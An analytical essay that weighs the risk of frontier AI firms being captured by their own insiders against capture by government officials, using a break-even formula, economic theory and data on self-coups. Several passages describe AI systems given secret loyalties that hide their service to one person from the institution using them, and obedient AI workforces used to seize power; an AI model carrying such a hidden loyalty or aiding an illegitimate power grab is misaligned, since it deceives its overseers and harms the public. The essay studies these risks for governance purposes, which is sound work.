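# Capture of frontier AI firms: weighing the risk from government officials against the risk from company insiders

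## What does it mean for a frontier AI firm to be captured?

A frontier AI firm is a company that develops the most capable general AI systems of its time. Few companies qualify, and the list changes as the technology advances. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Legislators need a sharper boundary, and California's drew one by scale in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. The act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model that takes a very large amount of computing. It also has a separate category for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

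A frontier AI firm is captured when a few people get around the board, owners and laws it normally answers to, and use its AI to gain or keep power they have no right to. Power has its ordinary meaning here, roughly the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, from the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, takes this definition from the sociologist Max Weber.

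In insider capture, founders, executives or a small group of staff get around the board, the owners and the law and use the firm's AI to give themselves illegitimate power. Suppose a firm supplies AI advisers to most of a country's ministries. Its founder and two trusted engineers secretly train the system to steer officials away from any decision that would weaken the founder. The board never agreed to this, and the ministers don't know about it.

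In official capture, office-holders use a firm or its AI to keep or extend their own power beyond what their office lawfully allows. Suppose the same country has a law under which a ministry licenses advanced models, and its president expects to lose an election in eleven weeks. Her chief of staff tells the firm that its licence will lapse unless it hands over a version of its model without the usual restrictions. Her office then uses that version to look for compromising material on opposition candidates and on the judges who would hear a dispute about the result. The culprits here are incumbents, the people who hold government office now, rather than the state as a lasting institution, which is one of the victims.

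Official capture can happen gradually and without soldiers. In AXRP's episode *46*, a 2025 podcast interview about the coup report, Davidson describes the self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office unlawfully seizes extra power. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The leader usually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists over several years, so the coup has no clear date. The general term for this is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, media and other limits on its power.

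### What makes power illegitimate

Both definitions depend heavily on the word "illegitimate". Anthropic, one of the firms in question, gives a usable account of it in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks three questions about any attempt to gain or use power. Do people acquire the power by methods that most would recognise as fair, such as building better products or winning elections, or by fraud, coercion and evasion of legal limits? Does the power stay subject to elections, courts, a free press and other oversight? Do the people involved act openly, or depend on concealment? Anthropic has an obvious interest in how legitimacy is defined. Still, the questions are fairly conventional, and the company tells its models to refuse help with illegitimate power grabs even when the request comes from Anthropic.

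The hypothetical founder and the hypothetical president both fail all three. The licensing law itself was proper, but the president fails because she made a private threat and used the model against the people who could remove or overrule her.

The same questions show what falls outside capture. A firm that makes enormous profits because customers prefer its product has gained power fairly, and courts and competitors can still check it. If a ministry refuses a licence because a model failed a published safety test, and the firm can challenge the refusal in court, the ministry is regulating the firm, perhaps badly, but not capturing it. Anthropic notes that people often seek legitimate advantage in ordinary political and economic life, and a definition of capture that included all of them would be useless.

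Good results do not rule out capture either. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, a philosophical paper on automated decision systems, criticizes theorists who confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as fairness, expertise and efficiency. By that reasoning, a popular president can still be guilty of official capture, and a founder who would govern competently is still guilty of insider capture.

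Lazar, a philosopher, distinguishes authority (whether the right people hold a power) from legitimacy (whether they use it in the right way). Company insiders have authority over a product but not over a country, so they fail the test of authority as soon as they seek political power. Officials start with real authority but fail the test of legitimacy. That makes capture by officials harder to recognise, since many of its early steps look like officials doing their jobs.

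Official capture, as defined above, goes beyond what an office *lawfully* allows, but officials help write the law. Anthropic concedes that laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, or could fail to anticipate capable AI. Davidson said on AXRP that he cannot be confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, forbids an army of robots that obeys only the president, though he thinks its intention is clearly against one. "Lawfully" should therefore be read to include constitutional limits and their evident purpose. If officials pass a statute that cancels the next election, the statute does not make their use of a firm legitimate. Some cases will still be hard to classify, and probably would be under any definition.

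### Two older meanings of capture

Scholars already use the word "capture" for two other things, and in both of them the influence runs mainly from business to government.

Regulatory capture is the more familiar kind. Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* quotes Carpenter and Moss, who define it as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, by its own intent or action. For example, an AI firm might persuade its regulator to adopt rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In introducing a book on preventing regulatory capture, the Tobin Project stresses that the problem does not affect all regulation equally and that good rules sometimes prevail over special interests.

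State capture happens at a higher level, where laws are made. Dávid-Barrett (2023) traces the term to work by Hellman and colleagues on the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in the first decade after communism, including the World Bank paper *Seize the state, seize the day*. *State capture in transition* uses the term for efforts by individuals or firms to shape laws and policies to their own advantage by giving officials illicit private gains, as when an oligarch pays legislators to write the tax code. Administrative corruption leaves the law unchanged but distorts how officials apply it, as when a driver pays a policeman to forget a fine.

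Official capture reverses the direction, because the official captures the firm. The older terms remain relevant because a firm that has captured its regulator has also disabled one of the checks on its own insiders. Ismail (2025) reports that people now generally understand state capture as close collusion between the state, usually the executive branch, and a narrow group of wealthy businesspeople. That resembles joint capture, in which company insiders and officials cooperate to use a firm's AI for illegitimate power.

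### Why control of advanced AI could matter so much

People have also tried to seize other powerful companies, such as oil companies and banks. The case for treating AI firms differently starts from the fact that anyone who wants to take or keep power illegitimately needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may refuse to carry out a policy. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit on tyranny, because a leader could use it to replace these people.

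They mean systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and they judged in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. They list leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likely perpetrators. If they worked through a firm, project leaders would commit insider capture, while heads of state and military officials would commit official capture. Because the technology has no precedent, the argument unavoidably rests more on reasoning and invented scenarios than on past cases. The comparisons below are therefore judgements about opportunity, not measurements, and they don't establish which group is more likely to try.

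One of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is an AI workforce with *singular loyalty*, meaning that it openly obeys one leader or a small group. Human staff are loyal only conditionally, whereas AI systems could obey unconditionally. Officials are better placed than executives to exploit this in the army and the civil service, where it matters most. A head of state can argue publicly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, cite tension with a rival power as a reason to move quickly, and win the argument by ordinary political means. Davidson observes on AXRP that such a president runs no risk of exposure, since he or she acts openly and claims the right to do so. Executives have the same advantage only within their own companies, where they can insist that the AI systems replacing engineers obey management. This would give them less power, though it could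 be a step toward gaining more.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Executives are better placed than officials to create one, because they control how the firm builds its models. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a chief executive whose obedient internal systems pass a hidden loyalty on to each new generation of models, until one is deployed in a ministry or an army. An official could also arrange for a secret loyalty, but has less need of one because he can demand so much openly.

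Executives would nonetheless face serious obstacles. A testing method invented years later could expose the scheme. Armies will also probably use many specialised systems, which outsiders may review, and Davidson thinks it may be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into all of them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, adds that executives could be deterred by doubts about their own system, since one built with hidden goals might also have hidden goals of its own. Davidson is only partly persuaded, because a company that already trusts a model enough to sell it widely would probably not start to distrust it at that point. He grants that a plotter would want to spread the system faster than caution allows, and that a real fear of misaligned AI would hold some executives back.

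*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Rivals with equally good systems could keep one another in check, but a wide gap would leave them unable to see what the leading group was doing, let alone stop it. By default, executives are better placed than officials to gain exclusive access. Firms already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI takes over AI research, those months could create an enormous gap in capability. A government would have to intervene quite heavily to get the same access. It could demand access on national security grounds or merge the leading firms into one state-led project, and the advantage would then pass to whichever officials controlled the project.

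The factors also reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access can use it to work out how to obtain systems that are openly or secretly loyal to them. Executives hold the technology and officials hold lawful force, so each group has something the other lacks and would need.

### Checks, vetoes and commands

Governments can try to restrain company insiders through mandated checks, which are powers over a firm that the law gives to a public body, such as inspection, licensing, a board seat or a veto. SB 53 is relatively mild, since it mainly requires developers to adopt written safety frameworks, disclose information and report incidents. A licensing law like the one in the invented example is much stronger.

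Among the stronger powers, the important difference is between a veto and command power. A veto is only a power to block an action. Command power is a power to order a firm to act, to appoint its leaders or to take its assets. Montesquieu made this distinction in *Of the Constitution of England* (1748), where he separated the power of "resolving", the right to ordain something or amend what others have ordained, from the power of "rejecting", which is only the right to annul. He thought hereditary nobles might be tempted to follow their own interests, so on matters where someone could gain by corrupting them, such as taxation, he would let them reject measures but not resolve them.

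On this view, an official with a veto can stop an AI firm from releasing a dangerous model but cannot make it build a tool for spying on the opposition, while command power would allow both. A veto therefore seems less useful to a dishonest official. The difference is smaller in practice, because an official who can refuse consent can also demand something in return for it. The invented president could not order the firm to do anything, but she could use her power to withhold a licence in this way.

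Davidson and colleagues favour more government oversight of frontier AI projects, and contracts that let the firm and the government each veto especially dangerous projects or uses. They also warn against centralising development in a single project unless other risks require it. On AXRP, Davidson criticises existing arrangements because they constrain the firms very little and include no explicit check to stop a government from demanding models without guardrails for its own use.

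Everyone in this debate can accept that founders and executives should not police themselves. They disagree about what happens once oversight is in place. An inspectorate that one government sets up to watch a founder will keep its legal powers after the next election, when a new minister takes charge of it. Those powers also give the new government leverage over the firm.

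## How can the two risks be weighed on one scale?

Economists have long debated a version of this problem, which is that a state strong enough to stop thieves and monopolists is also strong enough to rob people itself. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) draws this dilemma as a curve, and probably offers the closest existing theory for comparing insider capture with official capture.

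### The institutional possibility frontier

The theory divides social losses into two kinds, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm private people do to one another, for example through theft, fraud, monopoly pricing or bribing a judge. Dictatorship is the harm the state and its agents do, for example by confiscating property or writing rules that keep out a favoured firm's competitors. Corruption can be either. If a factory owner pays an inspector to overlook a dangerous machine, the bribe counts as disorder, but if the inspector invents a pointless rule to collect bribes, that counts as dictatorship. Under this theory, insider capture is an extreme case of disorder and official capture an extreme case of dictatorship.

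Djankov and colleagues plot losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis, in the same units. Each institution a society could adopt is a point on the chart. The *institutional possibility frontier* is the curve through the best available points, where the society cannot reduce disorder without accepting more dictatorship. Djankov and colleagues assume that the first additions to state power reduce disorder much more than later ones do, so the curve slopes downward and gradually flattens.

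The total loss is the loss from private abuse plus the loss from state abuse, so points with the same total lie on a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The best institution is at the point where the lowest such line touches the curve. There, slightly more state power would reduce private abuse by as much as it increased state abuse.

That point differs between countries. Djankov and colleagues use *civic capital* to mean whatever determines how close the whole curve comes to zero loss, roughly a society's capacity to cooperate. In their example, Sweden could get decent results from almost any policy, while property in Albania would be insecure even under a perfect balance. The slope of the curve also varies. Where government is transparent and the press is free, extra state power brings less abuse, so a society can sensibly use more of it. A licensing law for AI firms that is prudent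 in one country could therefore be reckless in another.

The theory ranks ways of controlling business on a ladder with four rungs, which Djankov and colleagues illustrate with companies that sell shares:

- **Private ordering.** A company tells investors the truth because it will want to raise money again.
- **Private litigation.** Investors who feel cheated sue, and a judge decides.
- **Regulation.** An agency dictates what companies must disclose, inspects their books and punishes violations.
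- **State ownership.** The state takes over the inspection, disclosure and sale of shares.

Some options fall in between, such as a law that specifies what companies must disclose but leaves investors to enforce it in court. Each step toward more state control leaves less room for private abuse and more for official abuse. A society should therefore increase state control only when the options with less of it fail, and the case for regulation is strongest when one side of a transaction can overwhelm the other.

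Frontier AI is still mostly near the bottom of the scale of state control. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The official scrutiny it describes was voluntary and included a classified benchmarking process. California's disclosure law is a mild form of regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a private governance system between private ordering and ordinary regulation. It would deal only with the gravest harms and have safeguards against corruption and over-regulation. A single state-run AI project would be at the top.

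### Where frontier AI strains the theory

Djankov and colleagues observe that states usually control armies and police forces because private control of them would be too dangerous. If AI could replace soldiers, the same reasoning would seem to support state control of frontier AI firms, but it assumes that soldiers can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that states have historically needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and that this dependence helped make their institutions more responsive. AI that did the citizens' work would weaken that dependence.

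This complicates the theory, which treats civic capital as fixed for most policy choices, including how to control business. While a government is picking a point on the curve for frontier AI, the technology may be moving the curve.

Technology has moved the curve before. After the American Civil War, railroads and other large firms maimed workers and passengers, drove out competitors and bribed judges and legislators. Djankov and colleagues think this shifted the curve outward and made it steeper, so that extra regulation did more good than harm. Someone who worries mainly about AI founders could reasonably expect the same to happen again.

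But advanced AI might also make the state more dangerous, to a much greater degree than the railroads did. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, draw on a related theory by Acemoglu and Robinson, in which liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and a state too strong for society to restrain. They argue that AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side, by improving state surveillance or by empowering private actors until they overwhelm the government. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how reducing one danger could increase the other, because governments that try to prevent misuse by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority could overcorrect and pave the way for an entrenched totalitarian regime.

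More state power may not always reduce private abuse. Djankov and colleagues give price controls as an exception, since these invite political favouritism and also cause queues and bribery. Merging AI firms into one national project might be another. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that a single project would probably make it easier to install secret loyalties undetected, because fewer independent experts could expose them. The project would also be less independent of the government. If so, merging the firms would increase the danger from the project's own leaders as well as from officials. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

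The theory's largest weakness here is that it describes a single moment. Writing in 2003, Djankov and colleagues judged that Russia by 2000 had become a democratic, capitalist economy with much stronger institutions than a decade earlier, and that President Yeltsin's successor could continue his programme and enjoy the resulting stability. That successor, Vladimir Putin, went on to dismantle much of that democracy. Their account of the disorder of the 1990s may well have been right. But whoever governs next inherits the stronger state, so any test for AI checks needs an estimate of who that will be, which a point on the curve does not provide.

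### A break-even test

Suppose a legislature is considering a new mandated check on a frontier AI firm. Five quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- *p* is the chance of insider capture without the check.
- *e* is the share of that chance which the check prevents.
- *b* is the chance that a would-be autocrat takes office.
- *c* is the added chance that such a leader captures the firm through the check.
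- *L* is the harm of each outcome, written L(insider) and L(official).

Without the check, the expected harm from insiders is p × L(insider), and the check removes a share *e* of it. The check does damage only if a would-be autocrat takes office and then captures the firm because the check exists. It is therefore worth having if

**e × p × L(insider) > b × c × L(official)**

This applies the same 45-degree line to a single step up the ladder. The left side is the fall in expected private abuse, and the right side is the rise in expected state abuse.

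The following numbers are invented, and all cover one decade. Let *p* be 2%, *e* 50%, *b* 10% and *c* 5%. The check lowers the chance of insider capture by 1 percentage point (50% of 2%) and raises the chance of official capture by 0.5 points (5% of 10%). It does more good than harm if official capture is less than twice as harmful as insider capture. If *b* is 20% instead, the check raises the chance of official capture by 1 point, so the good and harm cancel out if both kinds of capture are equally harmful.

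The table changes one invented input at a time. The last column gives the break-even ratio. If official capture is more than that many times as harmful as insider capture, the check does more harm than good.

| Change from the starting case | Insider capture removed (points) | Official capture added (points) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| b = 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
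| p = 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e = 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c = 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| c = 20% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Because the formula only multiplies, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *e* or halving *b* or *c*. The answer therefore depends most on whichever input people are most unsure about. There is some historical evidence about *b* and much less about *p*. *c* is probably the most troublesome input, since informed people could put it at almost nothing or at 20%, and that range alone is enough to reverse the conclusion. The harms are hard to compare too, partly because they depend on how long each kind of capture would last.

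The case for a substantial *c* is mostly about vague legal language. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Web Directions' summary of an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports his warning that broad terms such as "catastrophic risk" could give future power-hungry leaders a tool for control. A minister could declare almost any uncooperative model a catastrophic risk, but would find it much harder to claim that a model had failed a published test of its ability to help make a biological weapon.

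Legislators drafting a check can't do much about *p* or *b*, but they largely determine *e* and *c*. Take two more invented designs, with *p* at 2%, *b* at 10% and equal harms. Inspection alone prevents 30% of insider capture and has a *c* of 1%, so it removes 0.6 percentage points of risk from insiders and adds 0.1 points of risk from officials. Inspection plus a power to appoint the firm's managers prevents 60% and has a *c* of 10%, so it removes 1.2 points and adds 1.0. Both designs pass the test when compared with having no check, but adding the appointment power cuts the net benefit from 0.5 points to 0.2. A legislature would miss this if it compared the whole package only with having no check.

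In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a check that seems designed to keep *c* low. Governments could block a model's deployment on the basis of third-party tests, but only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The law would also have to protect firms against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei runs a company that would be subject to this law, so he has his own reasons to want it narrow, but he also says that AI cannot safely be entrusted fully to either governments or companies.

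However, none of the four areas covers insider capture. Tests for loss of control might reveal a secret loyalty, but a founder who openly used an obedient internal model to gain power could pass the tests in all four areas. The narrow scope that keeps *c* low might therefore keep *e* low as well, at least for insider capture. Amodei would address the risk from company leaders partly through stronger separation of powers inside firms, which is a different kind of check.

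### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that insiders and officials act separately. If they act together, a check that relies on officials to stop insiders would do little or nothing to prevent capture.

It also treats the inputs as independent, though the same government that might abuse a check has to enforce it. Suppose a would-be autocrat in office never uses the check against friendly executives. In the starting case, the check then works only in the 90% of futures without such a leader, so it removes 0.9 points of risk instead of 1, which hardly matters. But with *b* at 20%, it removes 0.8 points and adds 1, so a check that would break even if the inputs were independent now increases the total risk. Forethought noticed a similar dependence when it compared one AI project with several. Either arrangement works well only if the US government does its job well, whether that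 is managing one project or regulating many. Switching between them therefore offers less protection against bad government than it might appear to.

Another problem is that the worked example puts both dangers in the same decade, but a law can easily outlast the danger that prompted it. Suppose insider capture is a serious threat only in the first decade, while one firm is far ahead, and the check stays in force for three. With *b* at 10% per decade, the chance that at least one would-be autocrat takes office over those three decades is about 27%. The check still removes 1 point of insider capture but now adds about 1.4 points of official capture, so if both kinds of capture are equally harmful, it does more harm than good. An expiry date would fix this if the danger from insiders really was temporary.

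L(official) is also easy to overstate, because a would-be autocrat does harm with or without an AI firm. The formula should count only the additional harm from capturing the firm, which could still be enormous.

### Could officials seize the firm anyway?

The most important omission is the power that officials have even without any new check. States already have armies, police, courts, taxes and contracts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) treats this as a reason to think that a private company is less likely than a government-led project to become a de facto world government. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control by force once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful.

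The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), argues more bluntly that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy that company. He was writing about Anthropic, which had refused to remove two restrictions from a Pentagon contract, one on mass domestic surveillance and the other on AI deciding alone to kill. The defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, a step that bars it from federal contracts and required no law about frontier AI.

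If this view is right, *c* may be close to zero, because it measures only the chance of capture that the check adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a would-be autocrat would capture the firm 60% of the time without the check and 65% of the time with it. Then *c* is 5%, even though official capture is the more likely outcome in both cases. Citing the full 65% as a reason to reject the check overstates its risk, since most of that danger exists without it.

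This is a good objection, and anyone who opposes checks because they "give" power to the state should answer it. But it does not settle the case for checks, for a few reasons.

The same assumption reduces the benefit in the formula. If the government would notice executives preparing to seize power and could stop them by force, then *p* is already small and a new check would prevent less. The government might not notice in time, because much of the evidence would be inside the firm. That supports a power to inspect, but does little to support a power to appoint managers, since the state could presumably impose managers in an emergency anyway.

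Punishing a firm is also much easier than secretly using it. A government can ruin a company by cancelling contracts and frightening its customers, but this does not give officials a working model without restrictions. An open seizure alerts courts, journalists and opposition parties, and engineers might resign. A licensing official who asks for special access during a routine review would attract far less attention. Officials can get some of the same results through threats, without licensing, so the difference is one of degree, and *c* measures it.

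Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Thompson slides from predicting that the powerful will crush a company to treating that outcome as acceptable. He adds that the United States is still mostly a nation of laws, and that a company that resists may win in court and so protect the rest of the industry. If he is right, legal powers make a real difference to what officials can do, and *c* cannot be zero.

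The size of *c* probably depends on the courts, and it should be largest where they are only partly independent. Judges there still enforce the letter of the law, so a leader who could not simply seize the firm can use a power that a statute gives him. Countries partway through democratic backsliding are often in roughly this position. Where courts are strong and independent, *c* is small because judges would tend to block both an outright seizure and an abuse of the check. It is also small where the leader already controls the courts, since he can take the firm with or without the check.

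In principle, *c* could be negative. Forethought expects that a government would intervene in a successful private project anyway, and fears that it would set up the resulting state-led project in haste. A law passed before then could let officials block dangerous models but forbid them to demand versions without safeguards for their own use. If the prohibition held, the law would lower both risks and pass the test whatever the other numbers were. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits of this sort, because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. The courts, and officials willing to obey them, would then have to make the successor comply.

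## Who is likelier to seek illegitimate power, elected leaders or company founders?

The break-even test requires a guess at both *b*, the chance that a would-be autocrat takes office, and *p*, the chance of insider capture without a new check. Political scientists have spent decades counting cases that bear on *b*, and their long list of presidents who grabbed power shows that presidents do such things. No comparable count seems to exist for *p*. It would contain few cases, perhaps only because companies used to lack the means to seize power, so comparing the two records could easily mislead.

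### Power grabs by leaders in office

The strictest count includes only cases where a democracy ended. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, found 90 such breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups accounted for 55 of them. In another 27, an elected leader ended democracy, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections, as Hitler did in Germany and Chávez in Venezuela.

Leaders in office now account for a larger share. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) puts the share at 39% and 49% on two measures that go back to the 1800s, but at 76% on Freedom House's ratings, which start in 1972. He attributes the shift to a sharp fall in coups and does not think leaders have become unusually aggressive.

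*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) uses a wider count, which covers any expansion of power driven by the leader, in democracies and autocracies. It includes power grabs that did not end a democracy. The total is 495 events between 1918 and 2019, by 279 leaders in 132 countries. The behaviour is clearly common, and many leaders do it more than once. But the total includes dictators who expanded their power, so it doesn't give a rate for elected leaders.

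Self-coups are a narrower category, because they are sudden and illegal. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, require a concrete, observable and illegal action by a leader who wants to stay in office longer or gain power. They therefore exclude the Bolivian president Evo Morales, who escaped his term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval, but include Donald Trump's attempt to pressure local officials and his vice-president into overturning the 2020 US election. On this definition, democratically elected leaders have attempted 46 self-coups since 1945.

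Other scholars define self-coups differently. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) lists 147 self-coups by executive leaders in general from 1950 to 2022, and another 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria. With that many borderline cases, any estimate of the rate will be uncertain.

More than four in five of the attempts that Chin and Wright count succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. But that figure covers only leaders who chose to try. A president who expects the army to refuse will usually not give the order, and plans abandoned in a private meeting do not appear in a dataset. A randomly chosen president would presumably be much less likely to succeed.

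Their data also allow a crude estimate of how often leaders try. About a third of the 46 attempts, or roughly 15, came in the most recent decade. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates countries' political systems, counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025 (*Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). That is about one attempt for every six democracies in ten years. The two sources define democracy differently and some countries had more than one attempt, so this estimate shows only that the invented 10% for *b* was not outlandish for an average democracy.

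### Are rich old democracies safer?

Most of the leading AI firms are not in average democracies. Treisman estimated how likely democracy was to break down, by any route, in a given country and year, based on characteristics such as income, growth and years of democratic experience. His estimates for a country like the United States in the late 2010s were very low. The last column below converts his yearly figures to ten-year risks, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

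| Measure of democracy | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |
| Polity | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| V-Dem | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Freedom House ("free" status) | 0.6% | about 6% |

He found that, except in cases of foreign occupation, no democracy had ever failed with an income above about $26,000 per person, or after surviving for more than 52 years. American income per person was about $55,000 in 2018.

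These numbers are a useful corrective to comparisons with the Weimar Republic, but using them as *b* would be a mistake, partly because they estimate the risk of democratic breakdown, and a would-be autocrat can take office, try to stay and fail. Chin and Wright's list already includes one attempt in the United States, so the risk of an attempt can't be tiny, even if the risk of breakdown is. An official who fails to end democracy could still do a lot of harm with an AI firm in the meantime.

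The model also gave fairly low odds to some famous collapses of democracy. On the Polity measure, Treisman calculates that Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, yet Germany's chance was still only about 5%. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so this doesn't count against the model, but it does suggest that a low score is less reassuring than it looks.

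Researchers disagree about whether a democracy's wealth and age protect it against takeovers by elected leaders. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik, 2014) looks for an age after which the risk to a democracy drops and stays down. It finds one for coups, at about two decades, but none for takeovers by elected leaders.

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) examines inequality as an alternative explanation for the recent wave of democratic erosion. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, identifies 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2022, including one in the United States. Inequality predicted erosion in more than 100 statistical models. The estimated risk was near zero in the most equal democracies and about 30% in the most unequal, and a long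 democratic history gave little protection.

Treisman had also tested inequality and found no significant link with breakdown. The results conflict less than they seem to, because much milder declines count as erosion than as breakdown. Poland counts as a case of erosion, yet the party responsible lost its majority in the 2023 election and gave up power. Erosion is arguably the better measure for *b*, since a leader who is weakening the courts and the press might also misuse a licensing law.

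More recent evidence points the same way. V-Dem's 2026 report finds that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Falling from V-Dem's top category is less severe than the breakdown that Treisman gave a 0.07% annual chance. The V-Dem Institute also names Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries where democracy has newly begun to decline. A *b* of well under 1% per decade now looks hard to defend, even for a rich old democracy, though how much higher it should be is mostly a matter of judgement.

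### South Korea's failed self-coup

South Korea is rich and had been a democracy for 37 years when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. He said he was acting against "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". He sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled and had been using to block his policies. All 190 legislators present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end martial law. According to the timeline in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, the motion passed just after 1 am, and Yoon announced at roughly 4:30 that he would comply.

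The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In February 2026, a Seoul court found that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection (Connor 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). Yoon appealed, according to the US radio station WYSU (2026).

In a separate case, prosecutors accused him of ordering drones into Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. If they are right, he had been preparing for about two months when he declared it. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeal court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026.

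Most leaders who try this succeed, but Yoon failed. Chin and Wright point out that he seems to have acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which is very unusual. GIGA, a German research institute, stresses how quickly opposition parties and civil society resisted. It adds that he had loyalists in crucial military commands and that a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

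The outcome was decided within a few hours, when enough legislators reached the chamber because too few soldiers stopped them. Yoon lawfully commanded those soldiers, but he still needed them to act quickly and decisively against their own parliament.

### Companies that ruled or toppled governments

The English East India Company is the closest example of insider capture on a national scale. Its private army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the region's taxes. It later governed much of India. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773 but did not end its rule until 1858, after a huge rebellion.

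The twentieth-century cases are weaker. United Fruit, an American banana company, was Guatemala's largest landowner when President Jacobo Árbenz began redistributing its unused land. The company lobbied hard in Washington, and in 1954 the CIA organised his overthrow. Historians still argue about how much the lobbying mattered, since the US government independently feared communism in the region.

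In Chile, the American telecommunications company ITT feared that Salvador Allende would nationalise its telephone business. It passed about $350,000 to a conservative rival in the 1970 election, with advice from the CIA. After Allende won, ITT offered the agency $1 million to help keep him out of office, but the CIA did not take the money. The Chilean military overthrew Allende three years later, and ITT seems to have had little to do with the coup.

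These cases show that executives will sometimes help bring down a government to protect their profits. But they are almost useless as evidence about *p*, for reasons that would bias an estimate upward in some respects and downward in others.

In all of these cases, the company acted against a foreign country and had a powerful state behind it. The East India Company fought under a royal charter, while the other two companies wanted the CIA to do the hard part. None of the companies tried to overpower its own government. An AI founder who tried to dominate the United States would have no real precedent, and a sceptic can reasonably say that this is because doing so is extremely difficult.

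But a banana company could not create a loyal army or bureaucracy. If advanced AI makes that possible, the absence of past attempts is stronger evidence that executives lacked the means than that they lacked the desire.

It is also impossible to calculate a rate for companies, because nobody has a list of the thousands of firms whose executives had a grievance against a government and put up with it. People remember United Fruit and ITT because something dramatic happened in both countries. The same problem affects elected leaders less, because the number of democracies and years is at least known.

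### Motive and opportunity

A leader's strongest motive is probably fear of losing office. Around 40% of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright count were explicit efforts to undermine elections or keep the winners from taking office. A chief executive who loses his job is normally still rich and free, but a leader who loses office can also lose immunity from prosecution. Leaving becomes even more dangerous once a leader has broken the law to stay. Only one leader in their data remained in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup.

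Founders, however, do not face voters, and some hold enough shareholder votes to control their own boards. Elections every few years remove some dangerous presidents and give the others a deadline that founders do not have. Founders also understand the technology better than almost any official, so they may recognise a decisive advantage long before the government does.

AI company founders have themselves worried that other founders might be tempted to seek illegitimate power. In an email that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". He noted that Musk had the same worry about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. These people knew one another well and were about to compete to build the technology, and they took the danger seriously. They may also have had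 other reasons for raising it, since they were arguing over control of the company.

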